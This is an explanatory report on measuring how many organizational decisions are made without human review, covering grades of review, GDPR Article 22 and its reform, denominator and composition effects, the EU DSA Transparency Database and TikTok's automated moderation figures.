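# How many organizational decisions are made without human review: the data and the trends

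## What counts as a decision without human review, and how the share is measured

Banks decide who gets a loan, insurers which claims to pay, online platforms which posts to remove, employers which applicants to interview, and government agencies who receives a benefit. Software now makes some of these decisions by applying a rule or a statistical model, and the outcome takes effect before any person has looked at the case. What fraction of all such decisions are made without human review, and is that fraction rising?

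In this report, a decision is fully automated if it takes effect before anyone examines the case. Human review means that a person examines the individual case and has the power to change the outcome. Neither definition depends on whether artificial intelligence is used. An old rule that refuses every applicant under 18 produces fully automated decisions. If a caseworker reads a language model's draft decision and can rewrite it, that decision has had human review. A manager who approves a rule, or signs off on 5,000 outcomes without reading them, has not reviewed any individual case.

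Anyone who has been wrongly refused something has an interest in how many decisions are made without human review, as do researchers who worry about slower, larger effects of AI. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems, to the point of existential catastrophe. In their view, current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this without a sudden takeover or a single breakthrough, and they list data collection among the things needed to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

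The measured share of decisions made without human review is evidence on only one step in this argument, whether institutions are handing cases over to software. It can't settle the rest because it doesn't measure how much influence people have over the decisions. Officials who write the rules the software applies keep a good deal of influence without seeing any cases, while a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends has very little, despite handling every case.

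### Grades of review

Between a person who checks everything and nobody checking anything there are several intermediate arrangements. From strictest to loosest:

- Approval before the decision takes effect. Nothing happens until a person has examined the case and agreed.
- Review of every case afterwards. The software acts, and a person later examines each outcome and can reverse it.
- Checks on a sample. A person examines some of the outcomes. If the sample is random and covers 10% of cases, a wrong decision has a one in ten chance of meeting a reviewer.
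- Review on appeal. A person looks only when somebody complains. People whom a lender wrongly refuses may appeal, but people whom it wrongly accepts will not, so appeals mostly catch errors in one direction.
- No review at all.

A decision counts as fully automated unless a person approves it beforehand. The other grades of review still matter, but how much depends on what a later reviewer can undo. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but if a doctor finds a wrong prescription a week later, the patient may have already used the medicine.

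A pilot in Utah is designed to move through three of these grades. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to let its AI write patients' first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Adults upload photographs of their face and answer health questions, and the software chooses from a list of preapproved creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For roughly the next 500, doctors review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, according to the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

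The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the details differently. Two independent physicians, rather than one, approve every prescription at the start. The pilot moves to the next stage only if the physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the software has not missed a single "hard stop", a rule that makes it block a patient or pass them to a clinician. Prescriptions are then reviewed weekly after the fact, and later through monthly audits of at least 10% of them. A severe adverse event or a critical system failure returns the whole pilot to physician approval of every case, so the share of unreviewed decisions can fall as well as rise.

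The measured share depends heavily on the choice of grade. Suppose the pilot serves another 1,000 patients after the first 600, with one prescription each, and doctors review 10% of the prescriptions in the later group. The AI would have issued 1,500 of the 1,600 prescriptions before any doctor saw them, so 94% would count as fully automated. But doctors would have reviewed 700 of the 1,600 at some point, so only 56% would have had no human review at all.

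An outsider using pharmacy records would get a third figure, with zero prescriptions counted as issued without human review. Every prescription in the Utah pilots is issued under the license of a supervising physician, who is the prescriber of record whether or not they have looked at it. A name on a file is weak evidence of review, and the same problem arises with any form that has a box for the responsible official.

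Other Utah pilots also reduce review in stages, but with different thresholds. Legion Health's AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before renewal and to agree with the AI in more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 after renewal, and the threshold rises to above 99%, or at most nine disagreements. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month. These thresholds are a sensible way to decide when to relax supervision, provided that the physicians would object to a bad prescription. If they tend to defer to the software, a high agreement rate doesn't show that it is accurate.

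### The legal test

The best-known legal definition is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

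A company could evade this rule by having an employee approve every automated decision without reviewing it. Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in February 2018, therefore require human oversight to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result and has no actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit score itself can fall under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on it.

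The authorities also asked organizations to record how much humans are involved in decisions, and at what stage, as part of the risk assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. Those records would provide much of the data needed to measure the share of decisions made without human review, but the GDPR does not require anyone to publish them.

The legal category and the statistical one overlap but do not match. Article 22 excludes decisions with minor effects and decisions about companies, which a count of fully automated decisions may well include. It does cover decisions with nominal review, meaning human review that exists on paper but has almost no chance of changing the outcome. Most figures on automation cannot separate nominal review from real review, and experiments suggest that the difference is not small.

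The UK has already loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling. Organizations may generally make significant decisions this way if they inform the person, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

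In the EU, reform is still under negotiation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objected that this moves the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions" (EDRi, 2026). Member states were also unconvinced at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the national governments negotiate, no longer included the changes to the structure of Article 22.

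EU governments agreed on their common position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament adopts its own position, which is expected in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the two institutions agree on a text.

Legal reform alone could change the statistics. A lender that employs a nominal reviewer only to stay outside Article 22 has little reason to keep one once the law permits full automation. Its recorded share of automated decisions would jump in a single year, even though it would scrutinize applicants almost as much as before.

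### The share and its denominator

The automation share is

$$a = \frac{A}{N}$$

where $A$ is the number of fully automated decisions in a period and $N$ is the number of all decisions of the same kind in the same period. $N$ is the denominator, the set of decisions that the share is a share of. Organizations choose different ones, often without saying so.

Take an invented lender with 1,000 applications in a year:

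| | Software alone | After human review | Total | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 200 | 500 | 60% |
| Refused | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| All applications | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

The lender could truthfully publish any of the three percentages, but the choice also affects the trend. Suppose that next year the software takes over the 100 refusals that staff used to make, and nothing else changes. The share decided without human review rises from 70% to 80% for all applications and reaches 100% for refusals, but stays at 60% for approvals. If the lender reports only the share for approvals, its figures will show no change even though people have stopped reviewing refusals.

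For online platforms the gap is wider, because leaving a post up is also a decision of a kind. Software might scan a million posts and remove 9,000 by itself, while moderators examine 5,000 others and remove 1,000 of them. In that case, 90% of the 10,000 removals are fully automated, 99.5% of all posts had no human review, and automated removals make up 0.9% of all posts. Removals are usually the most useful denominator for studying wrongful deletion, since they are the cases in which the platform acted against a user, but studying harmful posts that nobody caught requires counting all posts.

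The share of decisions made without human review can rise even when the number of reviews grows. An agency that decides 1,000 cases and reviews 500 has an automation share of 50%. If it later decides 4,000 cases and reviews 1,000, its share is 75%, yet its staff review twice as many cases as before. Each case is less likely to be reviewed, although people do more reviewing in total. The automation share reflects only the likelihood of review, which is what matters to an applicant.

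### Changes in the total when no organization changes

Most published figures combine many organizations. The overall share is then a weighted average, $a = \sum_i w_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the automation share of organization $i$ and $w_i$ is its part of all the decisions. Between two periods the change in the total splits exactly into two sums:

$$\Delta a = \sum_i \bar{w}_i \, \Delta a_i + \sum_i \bar{a}_i \, \Delta w_i$$

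A bar over a term means its average over the two periods. The first sum is the part of the change that comes from individual organizations reviewing less or more than they did, and the second is the part that comes from changes in their weights.

Consider a traditional bank that automates 20% of its loan decisions and an online lender that automates 90%. Neither changes its practice.

| | Bank's decisions | Online lender's decisions | Fully automated | Overall share |
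|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 800 | 200 | 160 + 180 = 340 | 34% |
| Year 2 | 500 | 500 | 100 + 450 = 550 | 55% |

The total rises by 21 percentage points. The first sum is zero because neither the bank's nor the online lender's automation share changed. In the second sum, the bank contributes 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06 and the online lender contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which add up to 0.21. The total could rise even if review became stricter. If the bank had cut its automation share to 10% in the second year, the total would still have risen from 34% to 50%.

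This is a composition effect, a change in an overall share that comes from a change in who or what is counted, with no change in how any organization decides. Some of these effects reflect real changes in how people are treated. If borrowers moved from the bank to the online lender, more borrowers now get a decision that no person has checked, and such competition is one way the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe could work. The total is misleading when the weights change only because reporting changed, for example because a large and heavily automated company began to file reports.

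The same arithmetic applies inside a single organization, with types of case in place of companies. An insurer that receives more small, simple claims will settle a larger share of its claims by software even if it treats each type of claim the same way as before. Separating a change in the mix of organizations or cases from a change in how decisions are made requires figures for each organization or type of case, but publishers often release only the total. Trends are also hard to measure across a break in the series, where a definition, form or reporting rule changed and the figures before and after are not directly comparable. A curve fitted across such a break partly reflects that change.

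### Decisions, systems and firms

Decisions can be counted only from records of cases, but some of the most quoted numbers on automation count firms or systems instead. Surveys usually report the percentage of firms that use automation, such as employers that screen applicants with software. Public registers of government algorithms list systems, so a program that settles two million tax returns a year gets one entry, the same as a program that ranks forty grant applications.

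The share of firms that use full automation, the number of automated systems and the share of decisions that are automated can give very different pictures of the same industry. In an industry of ten firms, one might take a million decisions a year and fully automate 99% of them with one system, while the other nine take 1,000 each and automate none. Only one firm in ten would use full automation, but 98.1% of decisions would be fully automated. If the nine small firms then automated all their decisions, each with three separate systems, the share of firms would rise from 10% to 100% and the number of systems from 1 to 28, but the share of decisions would rise only from 98.1% to 99.0%. A survey of firms would show a large change, and the small firms' customers would experience one, but they make up fewer than one in a hundred of the people the industry makes decisions about.

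## Legally required records: the EU database of content moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to file a public record when they remove or restrict something a user has posted. Each record has a field for whether software made the decision. Anyone can download billions of these records for free, but they are a poor guide to how much human review remains, mainly because each platform decides for itself which decisions to call automated.

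### How a record comes about

When a platform takes down a user's video, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, and the law or clause of the platform's terms on which it is based. It must also disclose any use of automated means. Platforms must also send a statement when they demote a post, put an age limit on it, stop payments for it or suspend an account.

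Article 24(5) then requires the platform to send a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission, which publishes it in the Transparency Database. The Commission explains on the database's front page that all hosting services must give their users statements of reasons, but only online platforms must submit copies. For example, a cloud storage company that deletes a customer's file must explain the decision to the customer but doesn't have to send the Commission a copy.

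The database opened on September 25, 2023. At first, only platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU had to file, and 16 of them filed statements in the first 100 days. The duty extended to smaller platforms on February 17, 2024, but many were slow to start. Nordot's *Companies see backlog in DSA transparency database* still described the delay that June. By September 2026, 367 platforms were filing.

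The database covers only restrictions. Platforms create no record when software scans a post and leaves it up, or when they reject a complaint. Article 17 also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam and an obvious candidate for automation. Even if every record were complete and accurate, the database would show the automated share of reportable restrictions, not of content moderation as a whole.

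### The two automation fields

Each statement has two compulsory fields on automation. *Automated detection* records, as yes or no, whether the platform used automation to find the content. *Automated decision* classes the platform's choice of restriction as not automated, partially automated or fully automated.

The detection and decision fields can differ. If software flags a post and a moderator decides to remove it, only the detection is automated. The decision is fully automated if software removes a post without anyone at the platform looking at it, even when a user reported the post. Only the decision field counts toward the automation share, because a person could review every case even where the rate of automated detection is high.

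The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical documentation for platforms that file in bulk, does not define "partially automated". A platform could choose that value because its software recommends removals that a moderator must approve, or because its software removes posts on its own and staff later audit a sample. This report treats the first case as human review and the second as fully automated decisions. The documentation is also inconsistent about the permitted answers, since its example error message gives "Yes" and "No" as the only valid values for the decision field.

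The interface rejects a statement if a compulsory field is empty, but it cannot check whether the answer is true. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied a sample of 131 million statements from the largest platforms. They called the system "automated transparency" and warned that its reliance on self-reported data makes inconsistency and manipulation possible.

The schema also has no field for what happened after the decision. If a moderator reverses a removal on appeal a week later, the original statement doesn't show the reversal. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a study of what decision records need to preserve, notes that the public copy also omits how to challenge the decision, although the statement sent to the user includes this. Readers of the database therefore can't distinguish a platform that reviews all its automated removals the next morning from one that never reviews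 them.

### The headline share

The Commission publishes the overall percentage of fully automated decisions over the previous 180 days on the database's front page. Around September 2, 2026, it was 43% of 3,804,771,378 statements. About ten days earlier, the Commission had put it at 42% of 3,714,634,412 statements from 365 platforms.

That one-point rise is not a trend. The two periods share about 170 of their 180 days, and the Commission rounds to whole percentages, so a very small change can appear as a full point.

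The front page has no history, so anyone who wants a longer series has to compute it from the raw files. These took up 4.1 terabytes by October 2024, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency database tools*, the manual for the free software package dsa-tdb. The package downloads the daily files, checks that they are intact and counts the statements with each combination of values, such as platform, date, category and level of automation. This shrinks the data to about a gigabyte.

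The Commission also publishes monthly aggregates, which go back to September 2023 and take up about seven megabytes a month. In *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Maynard describes using them to build a public dashboard with monthly counts for the 60 platforms that file the most statements, which account for 99.97% of the total. A monthly automation share is easy to calculate from such data, but the share for all platforms combined has almost no useful meaning.

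### The weight of Google Shopping

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found that platforms filed 1.49 billion statements in the first 100 days, and that 67.8% of them came from Google Shopping. The eight largest social media platforms in the EU (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube) together filed 23.8%. The online fashion retailer Zalando filed nine statements.

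According to Maynard, almost all of Google Shopping's statements concern product listings that it removed as out of scope for the service. How Google labels these removals largely determines the overall share of statements marked fully automated. In the first 100 days, that share would have been at least 68% if Google had marked all of them fully automated, and at most 32% if it had marked none of them that way.

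The mix can also change within weeks. EPIC, a US privacy organization, reported in its notice *European Commission Publishes Interactive Summary of Platform Content Moderation Data* (2024) that the Commission's dashboard covered nearly 3.5 billion statements by the start of February 2024, over 2.8 billion of them from Google Shopping. Compared with the count for the first 100 days, these figures imply that Google Shopping filed about nine in ten of the statements added in January. Its share of the running total rose from 68% to about 80% in a month.

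The number of statements filed has since varied widely. *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions*, an undated analysis by kamanda, counted more than 10 billion over six months, when 154 platforms were filing. In the 180 days to September 2026, more than twice as many platforms filed fewer than 4 billion. A fall that large must come mostly from a few very large filers, so the changing mix of statements across platforms has probably affected the headline share.

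Commerce still dominates the database. In 2026, two of the three most frequently reported violations on its front page were prohibited or unsafe products and missing consumer information. The eight social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, equal to about a sixth of the 3.8 billion the database received in the latest 180 days.

Maynard found that Google Shopping files a large majority of all statements. If that was still true in 2026, Google can't have marked all its delistings as fully automated, because the overall share would then have been above 50%, not 43%. The overall figure for content moderation in Europe may therefore depend mainly on how one company classifies the removal of product listings.

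### What social media platforms reported in 2023

Leaving out the marketplaces helps, but another problem is that the social media platforms report very different levels of automation. Trujillo and colleagues analyzed all 353 million statements that the eight platforms filed in the first 100 days and found that these levels covered almost the whole possible range.

TikTok marked 92% of its statements as automated in both detection and decision. X marked none of its statements as automated in either. Facebook and Instagram reported no fully automated decisions, but 99% of Facebook's statements and 93% of Instagram's combined automated detection with a partially automated decision. Pinterest marked 98% of its statements as found by people and decided partly by software. LinkedIn mostly reported that software found the content and a person decided. YouTube reported every combination, with 28%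 of its statements fully automated.

Trujillo and colleagues checked whether these large differences reflect real differences in how the companies work. They compared the statements with the platforms' transparency reports, the periodic moderation summaries that the DSA also requires, and found the two sources incompatible for several platforms.

Meta reported that between late April and the end of September 2023 it automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content on Facebook and 75.1 million on Instagram. These made up 94% and 98% of each platform's removals of unpaid content. Yet in the database, Meta marked no decision on either platform as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially" because its staff check the software's accuracy afterwards. They disagree with that choice because no person takes part in the removal itself, and under the definition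 used in this report they are right. Meta's reports are probably the better guide, because Meta explains in them how the removals work, while the database has only an undefined label.

X's figures are harder to explain. In its report for August 28 to October 20, 2023, X counted 56,000 actions on content, 36.5% of them automated, and 2 million actions on accounts, 74.3% of them automated. In the database, it filed 466,400 statements over 100 days and marked every one as manual. Part of the gap in numbers may be legitimate, because 95% of the account actions concerned platform manipulation and spam, some of which Article 17 may exempt, but that doesn't explain why the database shows no automation. According to its own statements, X acted on every item on the day it appeared, although 99.8% of the items were synthetic media, such as AI-generated pornography. Trujillo and colleagues consider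 it implausible that moderators did all this by hand on the same day.

TikTok's figures conflict in the opposite direction. Its report, which covers only September 2023, puts the share of non-advertising content removed automatically at 45%, while the comparable figure in the database was 95%. The two sources cover periods that barely overlap, and they may also count different things. More than half of TikTok's statements concerned text rather than video, so a count that gives more weight to videos could produce a lower percentage. Neither figure is obviously wrong, but whether TikTok's moderation appears mostly automated or mostly human depends on which source a researcher uses.

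The dates of decisions sometimes help show whether a platform's "automated" or "manual" labels are believable. LinkedIn marked only 21% of its decisions as automated, and it submitted far fewer statements at weekends and over the winter holidays, as expected if moderators made many of the decisions. On October 5, 2023, YouTube restricted 732,400 items, against a daily median of 112,800. Nearly all were advertisements, and YouTube marked the decisions as manual. Moderators could hardly have examined more than six times the usual number of items in one day, so somebody probably made one decision about a whole class of advertisements, and software applied it to each one without human review.

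Pooling the platforms hides these differences. Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied the first 60 days, found that automated moderation predominated, and used a regression to examine where platforms relied on it. Trujillo and colleagues point out that the regression merged the different levels of automation and that TikTok supplied more than 60% of the data, so the result mostly describes TikTok. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and concluded that the platforms enforce the vast majority of decisions automatically. Any such conclusion depends on how "partially automated" decisions are counted. Counting them as automated raises Facebook's automated share in late 2023 from zero to 99%.

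### The 2025 reporting rules

In 2025 the Commission tried to make the database and platforms' transparency reports comparable. On July 1, new rules took effect that gave all platforms the same report templates, and the Commission changed the database's schema to match.

The change breaks some of the data series. The European Commission renamed the catch-all category "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", removed the category for pornography and added others, such as cyber violence. A series for any of these categories has to start again in July 2025. The Commission's list of changes doesn't include the two automation fields, so their series have no formal break. But platforms had to rework their reporting systems, and any of them could have changed how it labels decisions at the same time.

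*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested whether the new rules had worked, using all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. Most of the labels had hardly changed. TikTok marked 91% of its statements fully automated, and Pinterest marked 99% partially automated. Facebook and Instagram still reported no fully automated decisions in the database but extensive automation in their transparency reports. X still marked almost everything as manual.

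They then compared the database with the new reports for restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative under their terms and conditions. These make up the vast majority of statements on most of the platforms, and the two sources should contain the same number of them. Trujillo and colleagues also compared the proportion of these restrictions that each source attributed to automated means alone. With samples this large, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they measured the size of each difference with Cohen's *h*:

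$$h = \left| 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2} \right|$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two proportions, and $h$ runs from 0, when they are equal, to π, when one is 0% and the other 100%.

| Platform | Restrictions in the database | Restrictions in the platform's report | Difference in the automated proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | Small |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | Larger than Facebook's |
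| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | Small |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | Very large |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | Very large |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | Very large |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | Very large |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | Small |
| X | None | 20.87 million | No comparison possible |

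YouTube's advertisements are the clearest case of a labeling problem. The numbers of restrictions in Google's summary and in its individual statements agree to within 2%, so both almost certainly describe the same events. But Google reported a much higher proportion of them as automated in the summary. The difference in proportions has an $h$ of 1.5, which is as large as the difference between 0% and 46%, or between 54% and 100%.

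Pinterest's counts also roughly agree, but it had the largest difference in automation. The detection field is probably the cause. Pinterest's report attributes nearly everything to software alone, while in the database it marks 99% of its content as detected without automation, which prevents a statement from counting as automated throughout. That 99% figure also fits poorly with the dates, because the median item had been on the site for 372 days before Pinterest restricted it. Such a delay seems more like software working through an archive than users noticing new images.

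The database contains fewer than 4% of the restrictions in LinkedIn's report, so an automation share computed from it describes only a small and possibly unusual fraction of them. For YouTube's restrictions on users' content, the figure is about 0.6%. The exemption for spam might account for some of the missing statements, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many.

The small difference between Facebook's two sources is misleading because it results from an adjustment. Platforms use the labels so differently that Trujillo and colleagues counted partially automated decisions in the database as fully automated for this comparison. Without this adjustment, the database share for Facebook would be zero, and the contradiction would be as large as it was in 2023.

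### What the database can show about trends

The two studies by Trujillo and colleagues make it possible to compare late 2023 with the second half of 2025. Four platforms filed more than 90% of the social media statements in both periods:

| | Statements per day, late 2023 | Statements per day, late 2025 | Fully automated, late 2023 | Fully automated, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1.85 million | 0.92 million | 92% | 91% |
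| Facebook | 0.79 million | 1.00 million | 0% | 0% |
| Instagram | 0.08 million | 0.29 million | 0% | 0% |
| Pinterest | 0.60 million | 0.92 million | 2% or less | 1% or less |

None of the four changed its reported practice by more than about two percentage points. Yet the fully automated share of all eight platforms' statements fell from at least 49% in late 2023 to at most 36% in late 2025. The 2023 minimum counts only fully automated statements from TikTok and YouTube. The 2025 maximum assumes that TikTok, YouTube and the three smallest platforms marked every statement fully automated.

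Most of this fall comes from a change in which platforms filed the statements. TikTok filed 52% of the eight platforms' statements in the first period and 27% in the second, which by itself lowers the overall share by about 23 percentage points. The fall is therefore weak evidence that social media companies brought back human moderators. kamanda found that people took at least some part in 43% of decisions on social media, which leaves 57% fully automated, in a period that seems from the number of filers to lie between these two. The overall share therefore seems to have gone up and then down without any known change in how the largest filers label their decisions.

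A usable trend has to follow one platform at a time, and that platform has to label its decisions consistently. YouTube's labels are inconsistent. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) found that YouTube restricted an unusual number of advertisements on July 21, 2024 and marked every decision as automated. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found another surge of advertising restrictions on September 30, but YouTube marked all of those decisions as manual, unlike those on the surrounding days. A few such days can greatly change the share of YouTube's monthly decisions marked as automated.

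Tessa and colleagues compared X's first 100 days with a later 100 days that ended in October 2024 and found no significant change, with 99% of decisions still marked as manual. Because that percentage is implausible, its stability provides no information about X's moderators. Meta's figure of zero is also uninformative, since it would stay at zero even if the company dismissed all its moderators.

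For monthly series, the date a restriction took effect is safer to use than the date the platform filed its statement, because a series by filing date would show gaps and surges unrelated to moderation. In the second half of 2025, TikTok filed nothing on 36 days, and its median delay between a decision and the corresponding statement was 17.6 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of that period, and its median delay was 30.9 days. The effective dates also need checking. Tessa and colleagues found more than 12,000 TikTok statements from a single day in May 2024 that dated the restriction before the post it applied to, though these were about 0.1% of that day's total.

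Composition effects can also arise within a platform when its mix of cases changes. Detecting them requires reliable categories, but platforms often choose the vaguest one. Across the eight platforms, use of the old catch-all category averaged 42.7% in the first 100 days and 41.0% a year later. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), which compared the database's categories with platforms' rules, suggests that poorly designed categories may be partly responsible, not only companies' unwillingness to be specific.

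TikTok has the most usable series of any large platform, and its data show no growth in automation between late 2023 and late 2025. The automated share could not have grown much, because TikTok reported that it was already automating more than 90% of these decisions when the database opened. The number of fully automated statements per day fell by about half, but missing statements may explain some of the fall, because TikTok reported making 259 million restrictions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025 and filed statements for only 169 million.

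TikTok also shows why the database is worth keeping alongside the companies' own summaries. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals in September 2023 were automatic. By late 2025, the automated proportion in its report was close to the proportion in the database, which was above 90%. The proportion of individual decisions labelled as automated in the database had barely changed over those two years, but someone who read only the reports could conclude that automation at TikTok had doubled.

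## Platforms' own counts of automated removals and of appeals

TikTok's labels in the EU database barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but its worldwide count of removed videos shows a large rise in automation. Both can be right because the database also covers comments and milder restrictions. TikTok publishes the worldwide count voluntarily, and Kieran Maynard's *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* indexes the quarterly figures from the third quarter of 2020. No other large platform has published as long a record of removals made by software alone.

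### TikTok's removals since 2020

According to TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2021), the company removed 89.1 million videos in the second half of 2020. Its software removed 8.3 million of these (9%) automatically, and moderators removed the rest. TikTok was relying on automatic removal in some markets, such as Brazil and Pakistan, because of the pandemic.

The TikTok totals below for recent quarters come from news sites that reprinted them. The sources are Trade Chronicle's *TikTok releases Q1 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, the South African site IT-Online for the next two quarters, and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) for the latest one.

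| Period | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Automation share | Other removals | Reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2020 | 89.1 million | 8.3 million | 9.3% | 80.8 million | 2.9 million (3.3%) |
| January–March 2025 | 211.2 million | 184.4 million | 87.3% | 26.8 million | 7.5 million (3.6%) |
| July–September 2025 | 204.5 million | 186.6 million | 91.2% | 17.9 million | 9.0 million (4.4%) |
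| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87.0% | 22.7 million | 8.4 million (4.8%) |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 96.7% | 6.0 million | 8.8 million (4.8%) |
| April–June 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 97.4% | 5.0 million | 6.3 million (3.3%) |

The first row covers six months, so moderators were removing about 40 million videos a quarter. By the spring of 2026 they were removing about 5 million, almost 90% fewer, although total removals had grown fourfold.

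The table's figure for automated removals in early 2025 is uncertain. Citizen Digital's *TikTok removed 450,000 videos in Kenya for violating community guidelines* gives 187,378,987, while Trade Chronicle gives 184,378,987, probably because somebody mistyped a digit. The lower number is more likely, since Nairametrics (2025) also gives "over 184 million". Using the higher number would raise the share by only 1.4 percentage points.

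The automated share of removals is harder to establish for the years between 2020 and 2025. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024), an announcement from October of that year, put the share for videos at 80%, up from 62% a year earlier. TikTok's *Bringing even more transparency to how we protect our platform* (2024), from December, gave a figure of "over 80%", "up 15%" on the year. The share in late 2023 was therefore about 65% if the increase is in percentage points, or about 70% if it is relative. So automation probably overtook human removal between 2021 and 2023, and most of the growth came before 2025.

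TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2022) counts a restored video as both a removal and a restoration. The percentages in the reinstatement column are therefore shares of all removals, though some of the restored videos will have been removed in an earlier quarter.

### The jump in early 2026

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the automated share of removals rose by almost ten percentage points, and the number of videos that people removed fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. Part of this was a rebound, because the automated share had dipped from 91% in the third quarter of 2025 to 87% in the fourth. But people still removed two-thirds fewer videos in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025.

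In the same quarter, on January 22, 2026, a joint venture took over TikTok's US service. It now publishes its own enforcement reports, as *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes. If TikTok's worldwide totals stopped including the US at that point, the series has a break there.

The loss of the US would be unlikely to explain the jump by itself. The US accounted for 13% of removals in late 2020. If its share was the same in late 2025, and 96.7% of removals elsewhere were already automated, people would have had to make about 77% of the removals in the US, against 3% everywhere else. TikTok doesn't describe any such divide. Its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the US venture filed with the state's attorney general about the second half of 2025, describes a single process. Software checks each upload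 before it appears, publishes the video if it finds no violation, removes it if it is highly confident of one, and otherwise passes it to a moderator.

The same filing points to a more likely cause. TikTok was starting to use large language models for moderation, which it expected could be faster, more precise and more consistent than people. TikTok's report for the second quarter of 2026 describes automated enforcement as "trend models and AI moderation", whereas IT-Online's summaries for the quarters just before and after the jump both use the older phrase "automated detection technologies". Language models may have taken over the uncertain cases that moderators used to decide, or TikTok may have started counting some decisions that people made with a model's help as automated.

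The reinstatement rate was 4.8% in both quarters, which could mean either that only the labels changed or that the software made mistakes about as often as the moderators it replaced. The direction of the series is well supported, but the size of this one step isn't, so anyone who fits a growth rate to the series should check how much the result depends on it.

### TikTok's figures for the EU

TikTok's reports under the DSA cover more kinds of content and show that automation spread unevenly. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok removed 12.8 million items in the EU under its Community Guidelines, 49% of them automatically. The automated share was 68% for mental and behavioral health, 33% for advertisements and 19% for account bans. For youth safety it was under 1%, or 12,001 of 1.9 million items. In the California filing, TikTok gives youth safety as one of two examples of clear-cut violations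 that its software removes by itself. If TikTok applies the same policy in Europe, software has taken over a category that people handled almost entirely in 2023.

TikTok's newest EU figure is the closest any platform comes to publishing an automation share as this report defines it. Social Media Today reported that in the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU, and its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review.

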